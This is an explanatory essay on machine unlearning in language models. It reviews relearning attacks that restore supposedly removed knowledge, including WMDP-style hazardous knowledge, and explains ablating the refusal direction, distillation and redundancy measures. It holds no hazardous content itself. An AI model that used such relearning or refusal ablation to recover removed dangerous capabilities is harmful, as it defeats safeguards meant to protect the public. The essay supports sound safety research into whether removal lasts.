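# Can measured redundancy predict whether a capability removed from an AI model stays removed?

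## What does it mean to remove a capability, and what is redundancy supposed to predict?

Large language models learn some facts and skills from their training data that developers would rather they lacked, such as private details about a person or practical knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Machine unlearning techniques try to remove such material from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Retraining without the unwanted data would solve the problem, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. After unlearning, a model stops giving the unwanted answers and keeps most of its other abilities, but it gives the answers again after a little further training. When Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, the models recovered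 88% of their original accuracy on the others, which could not be guessed from the facts used for fine-tuning.

Redundancy is one possible explanation for why a removed capability returns. If a network stores a capability in several places, or can compute it by several routes, an intervention may disable one and leave another intact. Measuring redundancy beforehand might then predict whether the removal will last. No published study appears to have measured redundancy in an untouched model, removed a capability, and then tested whether it recovers under attack, so the evidence comes from results about separate parts of the argument.

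### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

For each token the model carries along a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a numerical code for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component and a second component, the MLP (a small feed-forward network), compute something from the stream and add the result back to it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with the token positions left out, layer $l$ does this:

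$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens. The attention component consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one and adds its own term to the sum. For scale, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small models for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* with 254 million weights, 16 layers of 32 heads each, and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token.

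Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the architecture doesn't force a fact to be stored in only one place. Two heads in different layers can redundantly add much the same information, and a later layer that depends on that information will work with either contribution.

A direction in activation space is a vector of length one in the same space as the residual stream. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that how far an activation extends along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. A simple way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations over prompts that involve the concept, then subtract the average over prompts that don't. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal (declining a request), using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

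### Unlearning, ablation and steering

Unlearning changes the weights. The researcher needs a forget set, which is the data or questions that stand for the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, on which performance should stay up. The plainest method that uses both is gradient difference, or GradDiff. As Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wrote it, training minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

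where $w$ stands for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set, and $L$ for the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The minus sign does the forgetting: making $L_{\text{diff}}$ small means making the model worse on the forget set and keeping it good on the retain set. Later implementations put an adjustable weight on each term.

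GradDiff's weakness is that its forget term has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, on a toy classifier, the term's gradient stays the same size even for an example the model already gets wrong, so the weights keep drifting. In practice, language models end up producing gibberish. Their method, NPO, replaces the forget term with a bounded penalty on the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability under the original model, so the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that its activations at a chosen layer move towards a scaled random vector on forget-set text and stay close to their original values on retain-set text.

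Ablation switches off part of the network while it runs. To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its contribution to the sum with zeros, or with its average over many unrelated inputs, and looks at what the model can no longer do. The same idea works for a direction. With $\hat{r}$ as the unit vector, directional ablation replaces each activation $x$ by

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$$

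The product $\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and every token position so that no later part of the model could put the direction back.

Steering adds a direction instead of deleting one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses $x' = x + \alpha r$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept.

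Both operations are less clean in practice than in the algebra. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the projected vector is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under directional ablation. In such a model, the target capability is lost along with all the others. A more basic limit applies to methods that act only at inference time. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, separates these from methods that change weights, and notes that they may suppress outputs without changing the underlying representation. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the inference-time edit.

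### Removal and suppression

Researchers usually judge whether a capability has been removed by comparing the model with a retain-only model, which has had the same training minus the forget set. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", treats this comparison as the only test. It describes lowering the probability of an answer and teaching a refusal as useful controls, but argues that they don't aim to reproduce the retain-only model, which might well answer correctly from what it learned from other data, or fail without refusing.

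A change counts as removal if the model regains the capability no faster than the retain-only model would learn it. It counts as suppression if the capability no longer shows in the outputs but enough of it remains inside the model to be restored with little training. The practical test is a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model to see whether the capability comes back.

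Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. A model is fine-tuned on all 200 and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned the facts from the fine-tuning, so building a retain-only model just means fine-tuning the same base model again without the ones to be forgotten, which takes little compute.

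WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models already have. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write four-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that are close to hazardous knowledge but don't reveal it. The version in general use has 3,668 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, and uses the general-knowledge test MMLU to measure what the model should keep. A model that guesses scores 25%. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That is fair for a model nobody has altered, but applying it to an unlearned model assumes that unlearning removed the knowledge, which is what needs to be tested.

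WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, which is the realistic case, but a true retain-only model would require a new pretraining run on filtered data. TOFU has a true retain-only model for comparison, but its facts are added in a late round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than on facts from pretraining. Success on TOFU alone would therefore not show that a redundancy score works in the harder case of pretraining knowledge.

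A model's answers can be a poor guide to whether unlearning removed a fact or only hid it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this using models known in advance to either contain or lack certain facts. Kaleem trained two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on the birth cities of invented people. One set of comparison models was never trained on the 48 people in the forget set. Another set learned them and then went through unlearning with the lower layers frozen, which guaranteed that the facts remained in those layers. Kaleem scored how well various tests separated the two sets using AUROC, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Tests based on the models' answers scored 0.51 to 0.58, close to chance, while tests that examine activations or measure relearning scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

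Kaleem then applied these tests to ordinary unlearning, and the results conflicted. After NPO on both models, and after RMU on Qwen3, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to identify the city from the activations) did little or no better than on a model that had never learned the facts. Yet the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than a never-taught model did. By the definition above, that is suppression, regardless of the probe's result. The models are tiny, the facts are single words, and the relearning comparison uses only one never-taught model per architecture, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger systems, but the warning against judging removal by a model's answers probably does. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found something similar in image classifiers, where most of 12 unlearning methods left the supposedly deleted information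 restorable from intermediate layers.

Suppressing knowledge more strongly doesn't remove it either. In Kaleem's GPT-2 experiments, a model never taught the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the average was −33 in one run and −36 in another, both less than 1 in 100 trillion. A model with no information about a person would not be expected to give that person's birthplace such a low probability. About two thirds of the gap also appeared for people no model had learned about, so much of it is general damage, but the rest is specific to the forgotten facts. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also finds, across a wider set of studies, that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

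### The hypothesis as a causal chain

Functional redundancy means that a model has two or more parts that can each sustain the capability if the others fail. The hypothesis is that the original model contains several pathways, each sufficient for the capability, and that the intervention disables some of them but misses others. If so, recovering the capability takes little further training, because training only has to reconnect the remaining pathways and doesn't have to build anything new.

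Redundancy is easy to confuse with distribution. A ten-digit telephone number written on ten cards, one digit per card, is distributed, and losing any card loses the number. Writing the full number on each of two cards makes it redundant, because it survives the loss of either card. A third property, entanglement, means that the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep share representations or weights. A capability can be heavily entangled with no redundancy.

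If a sufficient pathway survives the intervention but the model stops answering, something must keep that pathway from reaching the output. The intervention may have blocked a late stage that all the pathways share. It may have weakened every pathway but destroyed only some, or the surviving pathway may be a backup that needs a small adjustment before it takes over. These possibilities call for different measurements. For example, a redundancy score that counts pathways in the early layers would miss a bottleneck near the output.

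A model can also relearn a removed capability quickly without redundancy. In Kaleem's frozen-layer models, the facts remain intact in the lower layers and the trained top layers block them, so a single pathway cut near its end is enough to produce fast relearning. Kaleem suggests that after NPO or RMU, the weights may remain close to the values that encoded the facts, even when the activations no longer carry a readable trace, which would be another reason for fast relearning. Fast relearning alone is therefore poor evidence for redundancy. Supporting the hypothesis requires showing that, among capabilities a given method has suppressed to the same degree, those that had more individually sufficient pathways beforehand come back faster.

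### Three outcomes and two moments of measurement

The phrase "to the same degree" is there because studies of unlearning report three different outcomes, often under the single heading of difficulty. Immediate forgetting is the drop in performance on the forget set right after the intervention. Retain damage is the loss on everything else. Recovery is what an attack brings back, beyond what the retain-only model gains from the same attack:

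$$\text{recovery} = (A_u^{*} - A_u) - (A_r^{*} - A_r)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the forget set, $u$ marks the unlearned model, $r$ marks the retain-only model, and the star means "after the attack". Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 20%, and an attack raises it to 70%. The same attack raises the retain-only model from 15% to 25%. Recovery is then 50 minus 10, or 40 of the 70 points lost. Without the subtraction, ordinary learning from the attack data would be counted as recovered knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison as a ratio of the two gains.

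A method can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. In a comparison of eight methods on TOFU by Dorna and colleagues, GradDiff scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting, far overshooting the 0.31 of the retain-only model, which had never seen the forgotten authors. GradDiff's utility score fell to 0.79. In Kaleem's Qwen3 experiment, RMU narrowly met preset limits on forgetting and damage, but then relearned the facts faster than the original model did when given the same training.

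A capability with many pathways might resist immediate forgetting, so a researcher who keeps training until the answers stop could do more damage and possibly also remove the capability more thoroughly. Redundancy would then go with harder forgetting, more damage and less recovery, whereas the prediction is that it goes with more recovery. Comparing models at a fixed level of forgetting partly guards against this problem, and Wybitul and colleagues did so for entanglement. They trained six models that differed in how much biology shared representations with other subjects. At equal forgetting, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter of the retain damage of the most entangled one under two of three methods. The main experiment measured only damage, so it doesn't show whether the biology knowledge would return.

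Their entanglement measure is an original-model score, which a researcher can compute before any unlearning. A post-unlearning score comes from the altered model, before anyone attacks it. J-Access, from Song, Liu and colleagues' *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), is a post-unlearning score. It measures how often a forgotten concept still appears in the middle and later layers of an unlearned model that no longer outputs it, and places the result on a scale between the original model and a retain-only one.

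Prediction is easier with a post-unlearning score, because the score can reflect both what the method did and how the model stored the capability. A developer can use it to reject a finished model or pick the best of several, but only after choosing a method and running it. Only an original-model score is available before that choice, when a warning of high redundancy could lead the developer to use a method that covers more pathways or to retrain on filtered data. To guide the choice, the score has to help predict the results of particular interventions. A single number for a capability's redundancy would be the same for every method, so it couldn't rank them unless someone had also shown which methods work on redundant capabilities.

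## How do relearning attacks tell suppression from removal?

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to test whether it still has a capability, but the fine-tuning can also teach the model that capability again. If a researcher trains the model on an invented person's birthday and then asks for that birthday, a correct answer is no evidence that the model had kept it. The experiment has to separate knowledge the attack recovered from knowledge it taught, and studies differ considerably in how well they do this.

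### The design of the test

The usual solution is to split the forget set, fine-tune on one part and test on the other. This works only if the facts are independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help the model guess the rest. The years of unrelated historical events are nearly independent, but the method doesn't work for a skill such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with others.

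Deeb and Roger define complete removal of a fact as

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure, $Y$ for the correct answer to a question, and $I$ for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help in guessing the other. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the year had been 1949, and the training data had reflected that, complete removal would leave the same weights except for differences due to randomness in training. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, so the test uses accuracy on the held-out facts after an attack as a proxy. High accuracy shows that information survived, but low accuracy doesn't show that it was removed, because the attack may have failed to recover it.

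Even with independent facts, an attack can raise the test score in ordinary ways. The model may get used to the question format, for example, or learn which answers are common. Comparison with a retain-only model corrects for this, provided that both models get the same data and the same number of training steps. Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on the held-out facts. After the attack, the unlearned model scores 0.70 and the retain-only model 0.40. The share of the capability that came back is

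$$\frac{0.70 - 0.40}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.75$$

A result of 0 would mean that the unlearned model did no better than one that had never had the capability, and 1 would mean a full return to the original level. If the unlearned and retain-only models start from the same accuracy, the numerator equals the recovery defined earlier. If unlearning has lowered the model's accuracy far below the retain-only model's, the earlier measure is larger, because it also counts the accuracy regained in reaching the retain-only model's starting point.

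### Recovery from separate and related data

Deeb and Roger's experiment is the model for this kind of test. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP with overlapping ones removed, and invented birthdays. They divided each collection into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, then fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. The 88% recovery cited earlier was the lowest for any method on facts from pretraining, counting only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material.

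That figure is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. It doesn't subtract the score of a model without the knowledge. In the example above, if the original model scores 0.80 after the attack, the ratio is 0.70/0.80, or 88%, instead of 75%. The retain-only model would get 50%, even though it has nothing to recover.

Deeb and Roger had no retain-only model for pretrained facts, but they attacked a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If something similar holds for pretrained facts, the correction for guessing is modest. For example, if the original model scores 70% and the attack recovers 88% of that score, subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the ratio to about 81%. Their conclusion that most of the information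 had survived therefore probably holds. On the birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, the ratio stayed below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these two methods left little that the attack could recover.

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested attacks that used data only loosely related to the target. In one experiment they fine-tuned an unlearned model on Harry Potter passages that never mention Hermione Granger, then checked whether the model would produce her name. In another they left one book by each TOFU author out of the attack data and looked for its title in the model's output. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on lightly unlearned models, and they succeeded less often the longer the unlearning had run.

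For WMDP, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on general background paragraphs from public articles, with no direct answers to the test questions. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10. After unlearning by gradient ascent (GradDiff without its retain term), the average grade was 1.27, and after relearning it was 6.2. Some of that rise may be recovered fluency, because the unlearned model's sample answer is close to gibberish and any coherent text would probably earn a better grade. After unlearning with RMU, multiple-choice accuracy was easy to restore, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content.

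They also ran a small experiment that bears more directly on redundancy. They trained Llama-2-7b on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps of relearning, the model produced "Mark" again in 100% of trials when the pair had appeared seven times in the lists, 23% when it had appeared three times, and 0% when it had appeared once. Repetition may simply have strengthened a single association, rather than creating more copies that made recovery easier. They didn't examine where or how often the model stored the pair.

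Hu and colleagues found that text related to the forgotten material restored more of it than unrelated text did, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that topic plays a limited role and that shared sentence structure matters more. Deeb and Roger's attack may also have been too weak. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) compared Deeb and Roger's method of fine-tuning on quiz questions with fine-tuning on raw text about the same subjects. Raw text restored about 5 percentage points more accuracy on average after RMU, but the choice made little difference after SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO.

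### Four regimes of forgetting

An unlearned model can also fail because unlearning damaged it overall. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sorted outcomes by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses, and reversible if relearning restores forget-set performance to about its original level. This gives four regimes, and developers want forgetting that is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

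Xu and colleagues tested six main methods: variants of gradient ascent and NPO, and training on random labels. They also tested RMU and three other methods as a check. They used mostly Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the material to forget was scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematical reasoning. They applied a single unlearning request to some models and up to 100 in a row to others.

After a single unlearning request, forgetting was mostly mild and reversible. With two of the methods, accuracy on the forget set returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. After 100 requests, whether relearning could reverse the forgetting depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Gradient ascent at a low rate reduced forget-set accuracy to 9.1% and retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to 6.2%, but relearning restored them to 80.0% and 65.0%. At a rate six times higher,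 both fell to zero, and relearning raised neither above about 2%.

To see what had changed inside, Xu and colleagues compared activations layer by layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. They measured how far the main direction had turned and how far the average activation had moved. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether inputs that produced similar activations before still do so, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each weight. After a single request, the main directions and CKA hardly changed. In the run that never recovered, the activations had moved a long way and stayed there. (Whether such measures can forecast recovery is a separate matter.)

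The study's design makes it hard to equate "reversible" with suppression and "irreversible" with removal. In the main test, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the whole forget set and then tested on it, and they defined reversibility by comparison with the original model, not with one trained only on the retain set. A model could therefore count as reversible because it had learned the material afresh. Several relearned models beat the original, with one at 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning had improved the model's representations, but extra training on the test material would be a simpler explanation. Irreversible collapse isn't removal either, because a retain-only model can learn the forgotten material when trained on it, and the collapsed model couldn't.

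Xu and colleagues found lasting forgetting without catastrophic damage, the outcome developers want, only when the attack was weaker. Using a method that updates selected influential weights, they lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. Retain accuracy had dropped by 9.6 points, so "non-catastrophic" understates the damage. The attack used none of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

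### Evidence from inside the network

Relearning shows that something survived but not where. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the place by putting pieces of the original model back into the unlearned one. They treated each MLP as a kind of memory:

$$M = f(W_K x)\,W_V = m\,W_V$$

The rows of $W_V$, the value vectors, are thought to hold factual content. The coefficients $m$, which the MLP computes for every input $x$, determine how much each value vector contributes to the output $M$. Unlearning might damage the value vectors, or it might change the coefficients so that the model no longer uses them. It might also change what the attention components contribute.

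Hong and colleagues used GradDiff and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another) to unlearn ten familiar concepts in each of two 7-billion-weight models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers. Where the component was a set of weights, they copied the original weights back, which is parameter restoration. For coefficients and attention outputs they used activation patching, which means running the original model on the same question and inserting its activations into the unlearned model. They scored the result as

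$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}$$

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's output scores. Full restoration gives 1.

Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together gave a peak above 0.9. The low score for value vectors is weak evidence on its own, because even intact value vectors can't produce the right output while the coefficients are wrong. The high score for coefficients is stronger evidence. With the original coefficients, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original output, so they must have kept most of their content. However, patching copies activations from a model that still has the knowledge, and near the output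 those activations may already contain much of the answer. The experiment therefore shows where unlearning changed the model, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model could compute the right coefficients by itself.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found a similar break near the output of image classifiers. These networks turn an image into a vector of features, and the last layer compares that vector with one weight vector per class. In a well-trained classifier, each weight vector points the same way as the average feature vector of its class. After unlearning, this still held for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's weight vector no longer lined up with its features, which they call feature–classifier misalignment. They also proved that under idealised conditions, with the features held fixed, one common unlearning objective makes the forgotten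 class's weight vector point in exactly the opposite direction.

One test used training on random labels to make a network unlearn a single class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Accuracy on that class fell to 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the unlearned network's features still recognised the class 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the original network's features. The same probe scored 77.4% on a retain-only model, which had never seen the class, because features learned from other images also help to recognise new ones. Only the excess over that score counts as surviving knowledge. By the calculation used for relearning, the surviving fraction is (92.5 − 77.4)/(94.0 − 77.4), or about 0.91, so unlearning removed little of this knowledge. When one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 was removed, the retain-only model scored 85.2%, higher than the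 original and all the unlearned models, so the probe gave no evidence of hidden knowledge.

Gao and colleagues then trained only the last layer, leaving the features unchanged. Most methods still brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero or near zero, with about the same accuracy on the other classes. Such accuracy tests therefore can't distinguish a change to the last layer from deletion of the features.

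### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

If surviving structure in the weights causes fast relearning, a model with new weights and the same behaviour should relearn slowly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models small enough to pretrain from scratch so that they could build a true retain-only model. One model, with 100 million weights, learned English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. The retain-only model was trained only on English. A second set of models learned arithmetic, from which they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

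They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities. One student started from the weights of the model that had learned both languages, and another from random weights. Both learned to match the retain-only model's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both students and the retain-only model on Korean, the student with the old weights learned it much faster than the retain-only model, while the student with random weights learned it about as slowly. The arithmetic models behaved the same way. The two students gave the same answers before the attack, so testing those answers could not have told them apart. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports a related result, in which differences between the unlearned and retrained models are hidden just after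 unlearning but appear after a little relearning.

A developer wouldn't have a retain-only model to distil, but could distil an ordinary unlearned model instead. Lee and colleagues unlearned Korean with GradDiff, RMU or a method that pushes the model towards uniform guesses, then distilled the result into a randomly initialised network. The new network relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, in some cases almost as slowly as the retain-only model. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a co-author's personal account, attributes the difference to structure in the old network that still supports the capability. Fine-tuning can most easily restore the capability by reconnecting that structure to the output. The new network learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't copy structure that no longer affects them.

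This takes a large amount of training. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues mixed the unlearned weights with random noise instead of replacing them completely, then repaired the damaged model by distillation. More noise slowed relearning but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched full retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation. On WMDP, with the larger Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little repair training, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

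### Blocking the spread of relearning

Training on some forgotten facts can restore others that are independent of them. Qian and colleagues propose that this happens because unlearning adds a shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set at once. In their account, training on any part of the set switches off the inhibitor, so the rest returns too. The facts need no backup copies to return, because unlearning left the originals intact.

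Layered Unlearning tries to build several inhibitors that cover different parts of the forget set. It divides the set into parts A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Keeping B and C during the first stage should force the model to suppress A by a mechanism specific to A. If an attacker later fine-tunes on C, the inhibitors that cover C should switch off, but A's own should stay in place.

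In tests on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-weight chat model, layering protected mostly in one direction. Training on quiz questions about C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26%, about what guessing gives, after layered RMU. Training on A, however, brought accuracy on C back to 50% with layering and 45% without. Training on raw text about C restored more than quiz questions did, raising accuracy on A to 36% even with layering.

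Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss surviving knowledge if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network. Layered Unlearning aims for something close to that. Its low score on A may therefore mean that the knowledge is harder to reach, not that less of it remains, and the partial return under raw text suggests the same. The inhibitors are still only inferred from these patterns, as nobody has isolated one in a large model.

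### Why recovery doesn't reveal redundancy

Fast relearning shows that something useful survived, but not that the capability had redundant copies. Kaleem's frozen-layer models are one example, and Deeb and Roger provide a similar one. They stored invented birthdays in the lower half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the upper half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Nobody counted the pathways in the lower half, so there may have been several, but one would be enough to explain the result.

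The same holds for the other experiments. Retraining only the last layer of an image classifier cuts every route to the answer at that layer, however many there were. A randomly initialised student inherits none of the old network's routes, so its slow relearning is equally consistent with the old network having had one route or many.

A model that had five pathways for a capability might also show no recovery, because the method destroyed all five. Researchers therefore have to measure the number of pathways separately, before altering the model.

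## What is representational redundancy, and how can it be measured in an untouched model?

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for at least four properties, which don't always occur together, so they have to decide which one they mean before they can count a capability's pathways.

The removal hypothesis requires functional redundancy, meaning that several parts of the network are each sufficient on their own. Duplicate information is a weaker property, because an observer could read the same fact from two places in the network whether or not the network uses both. A concept may also extend along dozens of directions in activation space. Finally, two layers or neurons may be similar, meaning that they respond alike to the same inputs.

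A transformer can easily have one of these properties without another. Once a layer adds a fact to the residual stream, the stream usually carries it onward, so the fact may be readable at every later layer. The information is duplicated and the layers may look alike, but every reading depends on the one layer that wrote the fact. A concept can also occupy many dimensions without being repeated. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, notes that the average activations for a concept's $V$ values vary along at most $V-1$ directions. A digit from 0 to 9 can therefore fill nine directions just because it has ten values.

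### Two units and one bit

Information can be distributed across several units without being redundant. Suppose two units, each either 0 or 1, store a target bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A copy code is redundant because both units equal the target, so the target can be recovered if either one fails. In an exclusive-or code, the units are independent random bits, and the target is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This code is distributed but not redundant, because one unit alone gives no information about the target.

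Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, used these two cases to introduce partial information decomposition. The method splits what several sources reveal about a target into parts. Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. For a target $T$ and sources $R_1$ and $R_2$, the parts must satisfy

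$$I(T;R_1) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$
$$I(T;R_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$
$$I(T;R_1,R_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

where $I$ is mutual information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The two codes, and a third in which only one unit holds the target, come out as follows:

| Code | Unit 1 alone | Unit 2 alone | Both units | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
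|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units copy the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 copies it, unit 2 is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target is the exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the definitions compete

The decomposition has four unknowns and three equations. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the last gives

$$\text{Red} - \text{Syn} = I(T;R_1) + I(T;R_2) - I(T;R_1,R_2)$$

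so ordinary information theory fixes only the difference between redundancy and synergy. If no part can be negative, that is enough to settle the three codes in the table. It doesn't settle the two-bit copy, in which the units are independent bits and the target is the pair of them. Each unit gives 1 bit and both together give 2, so the difference is zero. One solution is a unique bit in each unit and no redundancy. Another is one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and nothing unique.

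Williams and Beer's own measure gives the second solution. They defined redundancy as the least information that any source provides about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_t p(t)\,\min_i I(T{=}t;\,R_i)$$

In the two-bit copy, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. Seeing either unit raises the probability of the true outcome to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. The minimum is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, so the average is also 1 bit. But the units hold different bits, so losing one unit loses half the target. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposed an extra axiom.

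*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument against this objection. Suppose someone relabels the target's four values 00, 01, 10 and 11 as A, B, C and D. Relabelling shouldn't change how much information the units carry about the target, but the target no longer has a separate part for each unit. When both units are 0, the first rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so perhaps they do share some information.

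Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. No formula can resolve all of the disagreement. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that three properties of ordinary information can't all hold in the decomposition. These are that no part is negative, that relabelling changes nothing, and that the chain rule applies. Under the chain rule, the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other given the first.

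Choosing a measure is somewhat easier when the goal is to predict whether a capability survives damage. The measure should give the two-bit copy no redundancy, since neither unit can replace the other. The more general disputes matter less here, but a redundancy score still has to come with its definition, because two researchers using different definitions could decompose the same activations and get different scores.

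### Decomposing a language model's activity

The number of parts grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four, so a full decomposition is impractical for a model with hundreds of attention heads. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, analysed pairs of heads instead. They had Gemma, Llama and Qwen models generate 100 tokens for each prompt in a range, and recorded the size of every head's output at every token. They estimated how much redundant and synergistic information each pair carried forward in time, and averaged each quantity over all the pairs that included a given head. They then ranked the heads by each average and subtracted one rank from the other. For a DeepSeek model, they used experts, which are sub-networks that the model activates selectively, in place of heads.

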